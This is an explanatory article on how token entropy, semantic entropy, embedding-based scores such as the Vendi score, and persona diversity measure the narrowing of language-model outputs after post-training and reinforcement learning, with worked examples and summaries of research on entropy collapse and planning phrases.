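# Token entropy, semantic diversity and persona diversity as measures of a language model's narrowing

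## The measures and what each one counts

Token entropy, semantic diversity and persona diversity measure how varied a language model's output is. Token entropy covers the next word or word-piece, semantic diversity covers the meaning of whole answers, and persona diversity covers the characters that seem to be speaking. Training a model to be more useful often makes it more uniform as a side effect, and researchers use all three measures to study this.

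A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To produce an answer, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it draws an end marker. This is called sampling. A setting called temperature flattens or sharpens the probabilities before each draw.

Developers first train the model to predict a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which can continue a recipe or an argument in a fitting voice. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes base models as able to play different characters by predicting what each might say. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, often followed by preference optimization, which makes the answers people preferred more likely. Reinforcement learning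 then rewards the model for outputs that score well. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

After post-training, and particularly after reinforcement learning, a model's next-token probabilities are often more concentrated than before. Whether the model has narrowed depends on which differences between outputs matter. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) argues that diversity has no meaning until someone specifies those differences, and points out that a model can use a broad vocabulary and still convey essentially one message. The paper describes a language model as a tree in which each node is a string of text, each branch is a possible next token with its probability, and a finished output is a path from the root to an end marker. The assistant familiar from chat products, if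 there is such a persona, corresponds to some of these paths, while refusals, other personas and gibberish correspond to others. Most of the measures below count paths, and they disagree because they differ in which paths they treat as the same.

### Single tokens and whole outputs

At position t in a text, the model gives probabilities p(1), ..., p(V) to the V tokens of its vocabulary. The token entropy at that position is

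H_t = −Σ_j p(j) ln p(j),

in units called nats when the logarithm is the natural one. It is zero when a single token has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln V, when every token is equally likely. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, compute it after applying the temperature, so a value describes a model at a given setting. They also stress that the entropy belongs to the position. The same word can follow a real fork in one sentence and a foregone conclusion in another.

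Token entropy is spread very unevenly, so an average over all tokens mixes very different kinds of token. Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, work through problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and computed the entropy at more than a million positions. About half (50.64%) had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% had an entropy above 0.672. Average entropy was highest for words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", where the reasoning can change direction, and lowest for word endings, scraps of code and pieces of mathematical expressions.

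Sequence entropy treats the whole output as one event. If Y is the complete output to a prompt x, including its end marker, then

H(Y|x) = −Σ_y p(y|x) ln p(y|x),

where the sum runs over every text the model could produce. Nobody can carry out that sum directly, but there is a way round it. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, adapt a classical result to show that the expected sum of the token entropies along an output equals the entropy of the whole output together with its length. The reasoning is the ordinary chain rule for entropy: uncertainty about the whole is uncertainty about the first token, plus the expected uncertainty about the second once the first is known, and so on until the output stops. A researcher can therefore sample some outputs, add up the token entropies along each, and average the totals. Part of the result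 is uncertainty about how long the output will be. The rest is uncertainty about its content at a given length.

Entropies are easier to interpret after taking their exponential, which gives the effective number of options. This is how many equally likely options would have the same entropy. For example, a sequence entropy of 2.08 nats corresponds to about eight equally likely outputs, since e^2.08 is about 8.

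Training software usually logs an average entropy per token, rather than the entropy of a single token or of the whole sequence. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, warn that researchers often use the name "policy entropy" for both this average and the sequence entropy. There are also two ways to compute the average. Suppose a model answers half the time in 10 tokens at 1 nat each, and half the time in 1,000 tokens at 0.1 nats each. Averaging within each output and then across outputs gives 0.55 nats per token. Pooling all the tokens gives 55 expected nats over 505 expected tokens, or 0.11 nats per token. Cheng and colleagues call the exponential of the pooled average generation perplexity, and contrast it with the branching factor, which weights each output equally. The choice matters most when output lengths vary a lot.

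### Grouping outputs by meaning

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to a question vary in meaning, ignoring differences in wording. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced it in *Semantic Uncertainty* because token probabilities can be split between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" even when there is no uncertainty about the answer. Their procedure samples a set of answers to one question, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy over the groups.

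Two answers are grouped together if they entail each other, meaning that each can be inferred from the other. A smaller language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, checks both directions and is given the question along with each answer. It needs the question because "Paris" alone asserts nothing, but as a reply to a question about the capital of France it entails "The capital of France is Paris." Each new answer is compared with only one member of each existing group, because an answer that means the same as one member should mean the same as the others. Kuhn and colleagues checked the classifier against 300 generations that they had labelled by hand and found it right 92.7% of the time on one question-answering dataset and 95.5% on another.

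The probability of a meaning c is the sum of the probabilities of all outputs that express it, and the semantic entropy is

SE(x) = −Σ_c p(c|x) ln p(c|x).

In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" (probability 0.5), "Rome" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The three answers differ in meaning, so the entropy and the semantic entropy are both 0.94 nats. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome" at the same probability, the ordinary entropy is still 0.94, but two of the answers now share one meaning with a combined probability of 0.9, so the semantic entropy drops to 0.33.

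Semantic entropy was designed to catch errors. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used it to flag questions on which a model gives arbitrary wrong answers. Across 30 combinations of task and model, it separated right answers from wrong ones better than plain entropy did, scoring 0.790 against 0.691 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A low value is welcome in that setting, because a model loses nothing useful by having only one answer to a factual question. It counts as narrowing only where several different answers would be good, as with a request for a story or a name for a cat.

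Farquhar and colleagues also proposed a discrete variant for models whose probabilities are unavailable. It estimates the probability of each meaning as the share of sampled answers with that meaning, and it performed about as well. With M samples the result cannot exceed ln M, so ten samples give at most 2.30 nats, however many meanings the model could produce.

How finely to group the answers is a matter of judgement. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some of the sampled answers gave only a year, and others gave a full date in the same year. The procedure put them in separate groups, so the model looked uncertain when for most purposes it was not. Longer texts are harder to group, since two biographies can agree on some facts and differ on others, or give the same facts in a different order. For biographies, the same team split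 each text into single factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim might answer, and measured semantic entropy on the answers to those questions. It is not obvious how to do the same for an essay or a story.

### How meaning and wording add up

One identity connects sequence entropy with semantic entropy, and it organizes much of what follows. Let Z be the meaning of output Y, with a fixed rule that assigns every possible output to one meaning. The joint entropy of Y and Z expands in two ways:

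H(Y,Z|x) = H(Y|x) + H(Z|Y,x)

H(Y,Z|x) = H(Z|x) + H(Y|Z,x)

Given the output, the rule fixes the meaning, so H(Z|Y,x) is zero. Setting the two lines equal gives

H(Y|x) = H(Z|x) + H(Y|Z,x).

Sequence entropy is semantic entropy plus the average entropy of wording within a meaning. That average cannot be negative, so semantic entropy cannot exceed sequence entropy. In the second version of the Paris example, about 0.33 of the 0.94 nats come from meaning and about 0.62 from the choice between "Paris" and "It's Paris" (the parts are rounded).

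Suppose two models receive the prompt "Write a story". The first always writes the same story, worded in one of eight equally likely ways. The second writes one of eight equally likely stories, each with a fixed wording. Both have a sequence entropy of ln 8, or 2.08 nats, but the semantic entropy is 0 for the first and 2.08 nats for the second. If the texts branch at the same positions, the models also have identical token entropies at every step, so averaging or summing over tokens cannot distinguish them.

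A fall in sequence entropy doesn't show whether semantic entropy fell, the entropy of wording given meaning fell, or both did. If a model's sequence entropy falls from 60 to 20 nats while its semantic entropy rises from 1 to 2 nats, its effective number of meanings rises from 2.7 to 7.4. Semantic entropy can't exceed sequence entropy, but this bound guarantees a loss of meaning only when sequence entropy falls below the earlier semantic entropy. For example, a model that had 2 nats of semantic entropy must have lost some if its sequence entropy is now 0.5 nats. If its sequence entropy is now 20 nats, its semantic entropy could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

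The same derivation works if Z is the style of the output, its plot, or the character speaking instead of its meaning, provided a fixed rule determines Z from the text. Yu and colleagues apply the same step to the strategies behind correct solutions, after separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Merging groups can lower the entropy of Z but never raise it, and the reverse holds for splitting them, so two studies with different rules for "same meaning" can report different amounts of diversity for one model.

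The bound holds exactly for the true probabilities and a fixed rule, but in practice neither condition is fully met. If the classifier that assigns groups is inconsistent about where it places the same text, H(Z|Y,x) is no longer zero, and Yu and colleagues note that the right-hand side of the identity must subtract it. Measured semantic entropy then includes some of the classifier's noise and could even exceed the sequence entropy. The main estimator of Farquhar and colleagues also departs from these conditions, because it replaces each answer's probability with a length-normalized version and then rescales the groups so that their probabilities add up to one. The result is useful for ranking questions by uncertainty, but it is no longer strictly the entropy of the model's distribution over meanings, so the bound does not have to hold for it.

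### What an average per token hides

Dividing entropy by length can make a large loss of persona diversity look small. Suppose a base model, when asked to introduce itself, plays one of 16 characters with equal probability, while a trained version always plays the same one. Training has removed ln 16, or 2.77 nats, of entropy from the choice of character. Over an introduction of 500 tokens, that is 0.0055 nats per token.

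Wang and colleagues found an entropy above 0.672 at a fifth of positions in mathematical text, so the average over all positions must be at least 0.134. A drop of 0.0055 would be about 4% of that minimum, and a smaller share if the average is higher. The comparison is rough because mathematics is a different kind of text from self-introductions, but it suggests that a model could lose fifteen of the sixteen characters with little visible change in a training log, where the average also varies for other reasons.

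A low average token entropy can also be misleading, because small amounts add up over a long output. At an average of 0.01 nats per token, a reasoning trace of 5,000 tokens has 50 nats of sequence entropy, equivalent to about 5 × 10^21 equally likely outputs. Sequence entropy only sets an upper limit on the diversity of arguments, so these outputs could contain many different arguments or reword a single one. The average can't distinguish the two cases.

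Entropy is also harder to compare when training changes the length of outputs, as it often does. Cheng and colleagues call length a major confounder, since base models often give shorter responses and instruction-tuned models longer, more structured ones. If a model goes from 300 tokens at 0.5 nats each to 1,000 tokens at 0.3 nats each, its average entropy per token falls, but its sequence entropy doubles from 150 nats to 300. Which number is fairer depends on the purpose of the comparison. Kuhn and colleagues observe that normalizing by length amounts to asserting that an output's expected uncertainty does not depend on its length. This is sometimes roughly true, but it can be plainly wrong.

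### Distances between outputs

Semantic entropy makes a hard decision about every pair of outputs: same meaning or different. Embedding measures replace the decision with a degree. An encoder, usually a smaller neural network, turns each output into a vector, so that texts the encoder treats as similar lie close together. Embedding diversity in its usual form is the average distance over all pairs of n outputs,

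D = (2 / n(n−1)) Σ_{i<j} (1 − cos(e_i, e_j)),

where e_i is the vector of output i and the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way. This is not an entropy, and the bound of the previous sections says nothing about it. Eight wordings of one story will usually have a small embedding diversity rather than none.

An average distance responds poorly to the number of different things in a sample. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, demonstrate this with toy data and propose an alternative. They begin with a table K of similarities between all pairs of n outputs, with 1 for identical items, and compute the eigenvalues λ_1, ..., λ_n of K/n. Provided the similarity function is a suitable one (positive semidefinite, in the mathematical term), these eigenvalues are never negative and sum to one, so they can stand in for probabilities. The Vendi score is

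VS = exp(−Σ_i λ_i ln λ_i).

It is the effective number of dissimilar outputs. It equals 1 if all n outputs are the same and n if no two have anything in common. The table gives the two measures for a large sample split evenly into groups, where outputs are identical within a group and have no similarity across groups.

| Number of groups | Average dissimilarity | Vendi score | Entropy over groups (nats) |
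|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 8 | 2.08 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 16 | 2.77 |

When a model goes from writing 16 kinds of story to 8, its Vendi score halves, but its average dissimilarity falls by only 0.06.

The last column also shows how the Vendi score relates to semantic entropy. When similarity is all or nothing, the non-zero eigenvalues are the shares of the groups, and the Vendi score is the exponential of the discrete semantic entropy. With graded similarities, it is a similar count in which answers can be partly alike. Ecologists have long used effective numbers of species, known as Hill numbers, which need the proportion of each species in advance and treat any two species as equally different. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the Vendi score to the whole family of Hill numbers without needing those proportions or assuming equal differences.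 The benchmark NoveltyBench counts distinct answers, which is a coarser measure because an answer that appears once counts as much as one that appears nine times.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 such measures in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They separate diversity into variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly the items fall among them) and disparity (how different the categories are). For each component, they built sequences of five datasets in which only that component changed, with 10,000 items per dataset, and checked whether each measure put the five in the right order. Some sequences consisted of artificial vectors and others of Wikipedia sentences grouped by topic.

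Average pairwise distance, the most commonly used of the 21 measures, did well on the artificial vectors. On the Wikipedia sentences, its average correlation with the true order fell to roughly half, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. The Vendi score reached an average correlation of 0.77 on those sentences, and the best measure, which first links the vectors into a graph, reached 0.88. None of the measures responded to one component alone, so a rise in any of these scores can mean more categories, a more even spread or wider gaps, and the cause can't be identified from the score. Ten thousand single sentences differ greatly from a few dozen answers to one prompt, so the errors may not be the same size in studies of model output, but the benchmark is still a reason to distrust small differences in average distance.

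The encoder matters as much as the formula. When Su and colleagues switched to an encoder that responds to style rather than content, the measures could no longer track differences in topic. More surprisingly, results also varied widely between encoders meant for the same job. Average pairwise distance was weak on both variety and balance with one encoder, reasonable on both with another, and strong on balance but weak on variety with a third. An encoder also has to compress an output of any length into a fixed-size vector, often by averaging, and Cheng and colleagues warn that this can dilute the differences between long texts.

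### The default character and the range of personas

The term "persona" needs defining because it covers two things that training can change separately. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona as the latent characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona, as long as their values stay consistent. The paper adopts a hypothesis from earlier work that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, and post-training then shapes fragments of them into a single assistant.

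A model's default character is the manner, traits and self-description it shows when nobody has assigned it a persona. Its persona range is the variety of characters it produces when asked to play different ones. Lu and colleagues put 240 questions to models instructed to play each of 275 roles, and the spread among those answers is evidence about persona range. They also asked the same questions with no instruction, or with one such as "Respond as yourself", and those answers are evidence about the default character.

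A model could lose variety in its default character but keep it in the characters it can play when asked. Developers generally want a steady default character, since a base model that might continue a conversation as anyone makes a poor product. A model with a steady default may or may not still be able to voice a convincing smuggler or a tired nurse. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "persona collapse" for a failure of range, in which models receive detailed and differing human profiles but their answers cluster together instead of spreading out as people's answers do.

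Entropy at a fixed prompt cannot detect that failure, because range is variety across prompts. A model assigned 16 characters in turn could have exactly one speech for each, all different. Its sequence entropy would be zero every time, but its range would be the full 16. Another model could have thousands of phrasings for each character and still sound like the same polite consultant in all of them.

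Even for the default character, the identity is harder to apply than it is for meaning. A character becomes apparent over many outputs, and a single short one, such as the answer "Paris", may fit nearly any speaker even though its meaning is clear. A classifier's persona label for such an output will be partly a guess, so the correction term for noisy grouping is needed again. Measures of character therefore need either long or repeated outputs or access to the model's internal activations.

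## Why falling token entropy was taken as a sign of narrowing

### Confident tokens and "mode collapse"

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 forum post from the AI safety company Conjecture, compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. When asked "Are bugs real?" repeatedly, text-davinci-002 gave almost identical replies, saying that the question has no single answer, and it often gave the next token a probability above 99%. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. The post called such drastic biases towards particular outputs "mode collapse", a term from image generation.

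Some readers suggested that training had simply lowered the model's effective temperature. *Mysteries of mode collapse* reports a test of this idea in which sampling at a temperature of 1.4 changed little. At 1.9, the text stayed close to the usual reply at first but soon broke down into word salad. After an edit to the middle of a reply, the model usually accommodated the change for a sentence or so and then returned to the same ending, sometimes word for word. The entropy at any one token doesn't measure whether different texts reach the same ending.

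The post originally blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a model of people's preferences. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* withdrew that explanation because OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 by a different method, which it later described as fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that human raters had given the top score. When other researchers tried the random-number prompt on text-davinci-003, which did go through RLHF, the preference for 97 disappeared. On some prompts, the base model had the lowest entropy. The researchers also pointed out that RLHF usually includes a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for drifting away from its starting point and should limit the loss of entropy.

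A KL penalty does not guarantee variety. With the usual form of the penalty, the ideal model gives each output y a probability proportional to π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β), where π₀ is the starting model, R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.01, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-reward output by e^10, or about 22,000. Two correct solutions with equal rewards keep their original odds, so if one was 100 times rarer than the other at the start, it remains 100 times rarer. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* concludes that, with a weak penalty and equal verifiable rewards, the objective tends to favour a single high-reward region, whichever optimization algorithm is used.

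One participant in the forum discussion doubted that token entropy was the right measure. If every story a model writes ends in a wedding party, the model has clearly narrowed, but its token entropy may still be high at each step before the ending. The participant suggested comparing embeddings of whole outputs. One of the researchers replied that he had tried this and given up because the embeddings put similar completions far apart.

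### The trade between entropy and reward

Token entropy became a standard metric to monitor as RLVR spread. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding problems. They calculated "policy entropy" by averaging token entropy within each output, then across outputs to the training prompts. By default, they used no KL penalty and no bonus for keeping entropy high.

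Entropy fell steeply at the start of every run and then kept falling towards zero. Averaged over runs of 2,400 updates, the first 200 updates accounted for 73% of the total fall in entropy and 76% of the total gain in accuracy. By update 800 the figures were 94% and 93%. Cui and colleagues fitted the relation between the two with

R = −a exp(H) + b,

where R is accuracy on held-out problems, H is the policy entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and dataset. Two constants were enough to describe more than 200 measurements. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, constants estimated from the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an error of about 1%.

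Accuracy rises in a straight line as exp(H), the effective number of options per token, falls towards one. The formula also implies a ceiling of b − a, which accuracy reaches at H = 0. A model that starts at 0.7 nats has made about 90% of the possible gain by the time it reaches 0.1. Cui and colleagues interpret this as the model trading uncertainty for reward, and they attribute the plateau to its inability to explore new paths.

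The curve fits very well, but it relates entropy to accuracy, and neither measures how many different solutions a model produces. It also describes training without intervention. In such runs entropy falls and accuracy rises, both quickly at first and then slowly, so a smooth curve can connect them even if neither causes the other. Changing the training procedure breaks the relation. Cui and colleagues developed a method, KL-Cov, that restrains the updates most responsible for the fall in entropy. verl's *Recipe* (2025), part of the documentation for a training library, reports that once entropy in the ordinary run had levelled off, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times as high. Average accuracy was nevertheless higher under KL-Cov, at 40.6% against 38.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 52.2% against 45.8% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

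Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with a bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its value before training. Entropy ended at 0.31 with the bonus and 0.018 without it, while average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 45.4% and 45.0% respectively. Accuracy before training was 20.4%, so the gain did not require the loss of entropy.

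### Why rewarding good answers usually lowers entropy

Cui and colleagues also explain why entropy falls. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every token a raw score called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Suppose an update changes the logit of each token a by a small amount Δz(a). To first order, the entropy at that position changes by

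ΔH ≈ −Cov(ln p(a), Δz(a)),

where the covariance weights each token by its current probability. The derivation is short. A small change in logits changes each probability by p(a) times the difference between Δz(a) and its average. Substituting this into the formula for entropy leaves the covariance with a minus sign. If the update mostly raises the logits of tokens that were already likely, the covariance is positive and the entropy falls.

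If a vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.802 nats. The table shows what happens when one logit rises by 0.1 and the other two stay the same.

| Logit raised by 0.1 | New probabilities (A, B, C) | Predicted change in entropy | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.721, 0.186, 0.093 | −0.031 | −0.032 |
| B | 0.686, 0.216, 0.098 | +0.016 | +0.016 |
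| C | 0.693, 0.198, 0.109 | +0.015 | +0.015 |

Raising a single token's probability lowers the entropy when that probability is already greater than one divided by the effective number of options. Here the effective number is 2.23, so the threshold is about 0.45, and only A is above it.

Under the basic policy-gradient method in reinforcement learning, the expected change in a token's logit is proportional to its probability times its advantage, which measures how much better it did than average. Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A and C lead to correct answers worth 1, and B leads to a wrong answer worth 0. The average reward is 0.8, so the advantages are 0.2, −0.8 and 0.2. With a step size of 1, the logits change by 0.14, −0.16 and 0.02, and the new probabilities are about 0.747, 0.158 and 0.095. Entropy falls by 0.07 nats. C is just as correct as A, but it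 loses probability because it started out rare and its logit therefore rose less.

Entropy can also fall with no such loss. A variant called the natural policy gradient changes each logit in proportion to the advantage alone. The logits of A and C then rise equally, so their probabilities keep their ratio of seven to one while B's shrinks. If training eventually removes B, the only wrong answer, the entropy drops from 0.80 to 0.38 nats.

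Something like this second process happens in real training. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) split the responses of a Qwen2.5-7B model into correct and incorrect ones. The incorrect responses had higher average entropy, and their entropy fell considerably faster early in training, when accuracy was rising quickly. Part of the early drop that Cui and colleagues observed may therefore reflect a smaller variety of wrong responses, which would not count as harmful narrowing.

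The covariance formula assumes that training can adjust each logit independently, as *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) states. In a real network the logits depend on shared parameters, so an update meant for one context also changes the logits in others. Cui and colleagues report that the covariance matched the measured entropy changes and stayed mostly positive throughout training. Jin and colleagues, however, found only weak rank correlations between the covariance and the entropy changes in their own runs. They suspect the optimizer caused the mismatch, because the theory assumes plain gradient descent and they trained with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step.

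The broader idea has better support. When Jin and colleagues trained only on tokens with zero or positive advantage, entropy ended at 0.015, compared with 0.88 when they trained only on tokens with zero or negative advantage. A model samples likely tokens most often, so rewarding sampled tokens tends to concentrate the probabilities, while penalizing them tends to spread the probabilities out.

### How closely entropy tracked the diversity of answers

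Much of the literature on RLVR infers diversity from entropy without measuring diversity directly. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) calls policy entropy a "direct proxy" for the diversity of reasoning paths. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise says a high-entropy policy produces a wider variety of responses. Practical experience supported this view. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) associates low entropy with less varied samples and slower learning, and reports better test results with a stronger entropy bonus.

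Jin and colleagues measured the relation between token entropy and the diversity of a model's answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems in four ways: with two strengths of entropy bonus, with no bonus, and with a penalty that pushed entropy down. At intervals during training, they computed an n-gram diversity score for the model's answers to AIME 2024 problems. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. The score is the product of five fractions, one for each n from 1 to 5. Each fraction is the number of different n-grams in the answers divided by the total number of n-grams. If the model gives the same answer twice, and that answer repeats no tokens, each fraction is 1/2 and the score is 1/32.

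Entropy and n-gram diversity rose and fell together. Their Spearman correlation, which compares rank orders and equals 1 when the orders match perfectly, averaged 0.88 over the four runs. It was 0.89 in a separate experiment on Meta's instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This is the strongest direct evidence here for token entropy as a proxy. The experimenters deliberately pushed entropy both up and down, which makes the evidence stronger than a correlation between two quantities that merely drift in the same direction during training.

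However, an n-gram score measures wording. Two proofs that use the same method but different phrasing share few n-grams, so rewording alone can give a high score. Such scores also tend to fall as answers get longer, because common phrases recur. The result therefore doesn't show whether the variety of methods rose or fell.

Pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 sampled answers is correct, is an indirect check on useful variety, because a model that tries several approaches has more chances to find one that works. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the correlation between entropy and pass@64 was positive on all five mathematics benchmarks but ranged from 0.13 to 0.59. It was −0.19 on a coding benchmark and −0.32 on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions. On the same coding benchmark, the Llama model had a correlation of −0.89. If entropy reliably measured the variety that helps solve problems,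 these correlations should be stronger and at least have the same sign.

### What moves entropy besides narrowing

Jin and colleagues identify three factors that drive entropy during training. One is clipping, which limits how far an update can move a token's probability from its value when the model generated the answer. With the usual upper limit of 20%, a token at probability 0.01 gets no further upward push once it reaches 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1, so the limit mainly holds back rare tokens. Raising the limit to 28% lifted the final entropy from 0.018 to 0.54, while average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.0%. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy* (2025) also reports that removing the upper limit raised entropy and that removing the lower limit reduced it.

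Entropy also depends on the number of updates per batch of answers, because more updates amplify whatever change is already under way. Updates after the first are "off-policy", meaning that the model has changed slightly since it wrote the answers. With the usual clipping limits, final entropy was 0.118 with one update per batch, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. With the higher upper limit, entropy rose during training, and extra updates made it rise faster.

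The remaining factor is the diversity of the training problems. Jin and colleagues grouped the problems by similarity and trained on 616 from the nine largest groups. Entropy ended at 0.024, compared with 0.118 for the full set. Average accuracy was slightly higher with the 616 problems, at 45.1% against 44.1%. Most of the drop in entropy seems to come from the smaller number of problems, since 616 chosen at random gave 0.029. Similar problems led to lower entropy than random ones at four of the five dataset sizes.

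These results make it risky to compare entropy levels between models trained with different settings, because changing one clipping limit can produce a thirtyfold difference. Yu and colleagues similarly call the overall magnitude of entropy "an ambiguous diagnostic".

### A minority of tokens carries most of the entropy

Even within one run, the average is hard to interpret because few tokens contribute much to it. In the mathematical text that Wang and colleagues analysed, more than 96% of the entropy comes from the higher-entropy half of the tokens. They call the fifth with the highest entropy "forking tokens" because the reasoning can branch there.

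They checked this interpretation by setting the temperature separately for forking tokens and for the rest. Lowering it at the forking tokens hurt accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at the forking tokens worked far better than raising it elsewhere, which could turn the output into nonsense. So some randomness at the forking tokens is useful, but the rest of the text mostly needs to be predictable.

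Reinforcement learning seems to act mainly on the forking tokens. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B for 1,360 steps and found that 86.67% of the positions in the top fifth by entropy were the same as in the base model. Entropy changed more at these positions than elsewhere. When they trained models using updates from forking tokens alone, an 8-billion-parameter model was about as accurate as when trained on all tokens, and a 32-billion-parameter model scored 7.71 points higher on AIME 2024 and 11.04 points higher on AIME 2025. Accuracy declined markedly when they trained on only the other 80% of tokens.

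Suppose a solution has 100 tokens, made up of 20 forks with 1 nat of entropy each and 80 routine tokens with 0.02 nats each. The average is 0.216 nats. If training makes the model write out its algebra more fully, adding 50 routine tokens, the average falls by 30% to 0.151, although the entropy at every fork is unchanged. If training instead reduces the entropy to zero at the two forks where the model chooses its method, the model loses different approaches, but the average falls by only 9%, to 0.196. Even a change at the forks needs careful interpretation, because "however" can introduce a rewording as easily as a new method. Later work looks specifically at planning phrases.

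The evidence for entropy as a proxy is also narrow, because Jin and colleagues trained only on mathematics and measured diversity only in answers to competition problems. They also measured the model's entropy on the text of the prompts themselves. It fell more on AIME problems than on the instruction-following prompts of IF-Eval, so a fall recorded during mathematics training may overstate the change elsewhere. In runs like these, falling entropy is good evidence that the wording of mathematical answers is becoming less varied. None of the RLVR experiments measured the style of a model's other writing, its default character or the range of personas it could play.

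## An experiment in which token entropy fell and strategic variety rose

Entropy averaged over all tokens could hide a change in the few places where a model decides how to approach a problem. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for such a change by tracking planning phrases separately from the rest of the text. They trained several Qwen, Llama and MiMo models, mainly on mathematics problems. In most runs, planning language became more varied while token entropy fell or stayed flat.

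Their preprint's abstract concludes that the variety of planning phrases is "a superior compass for measuring strategic exploration" and that token entropy is misleading. The abstract published at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, omits this claim. The training results support part of the claim, but measuring the variety of planning phrases also has problems.

### Finding and counting planning phrases

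Wang, Xu and colleagues divide the tokens in a solution into planning tokens and execution tokens. Planning tokens belong to phrases that steer the argument, for example by drawing a deduction ("we can use the fact that"), opening a new branch ("let's try a different approach") or returning to an earlier point ("but the problem mentions that"). All other tokens, including calculations and formatting, are execution tokens.

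To build a list of planning phrases, which they call strategic grams, the researchers sampled correct solutions from the model at different points in training and extracted every run of three to five tokens. Google's Gemini 2.5 picked out the runs that served a strategic function. The researchers then read solutions by hand and added phrases that Gemini had missed.

The final list is less selective than this procedure suggests. Entries such as "this approach isn't working" and "let's try a different angle" signal a change of strategy, but the list also contains single words, including "so", "since", "now" and "okay", and routine phrases such as "need to find" and "rearrange the equation". "Therefore" and "thus" are separate entries.

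If f(g) is the share of all planning phrases in the sampled text that are phrase g, then the strategic-gram entropy is

H_SG = −Σ_g f(g) ln f(g).

The paper calls this quantity "semantic entropy", but it is not the measure that Kuhn and colleagues introduced under that name. The paper's measure uses only phrase counts, not the model's probabilities or the meaning of whole answers. If a model's only planning phrase is "therefore", and after training it alternates evenly between "therefore" and "thus", its strategic-gram entropy rises from 0 to 0.69 nats even though its strategy is the same.

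The team also computed the conditional entropy of the procedural phrases that follow each planning phrase. This indicates how many different ways the model carries out a planned step.

### Two phases of training

The main training algorithm was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which is common in RLVR. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Every token in the answer receives the same advantage, whether it belongs to the plan or to the arithmetic.

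Wang, Xu and colleagues describe two overlapping phases. In the first, the model becomes reliable at routine steps. The perplexity of execution tokens, which is lower when the model assigns them higher probability, drops sharply and then levels off, and their entropy falls too. In the second phase, strategic-gram entropy rises along with accuracy and solution length. The conditional entropy stays roughly constant, which the team takes to mean that the model gains little from finding new ways to do the same arithmetic.

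Execution tokens make up most of a solution, so average token entropy can fall as the model predicts them with more certainty, even if it loses no strategies. The two measures diverged most clearly in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, where token entropy stayed almost constant while strategic-gram entropy kept rising.

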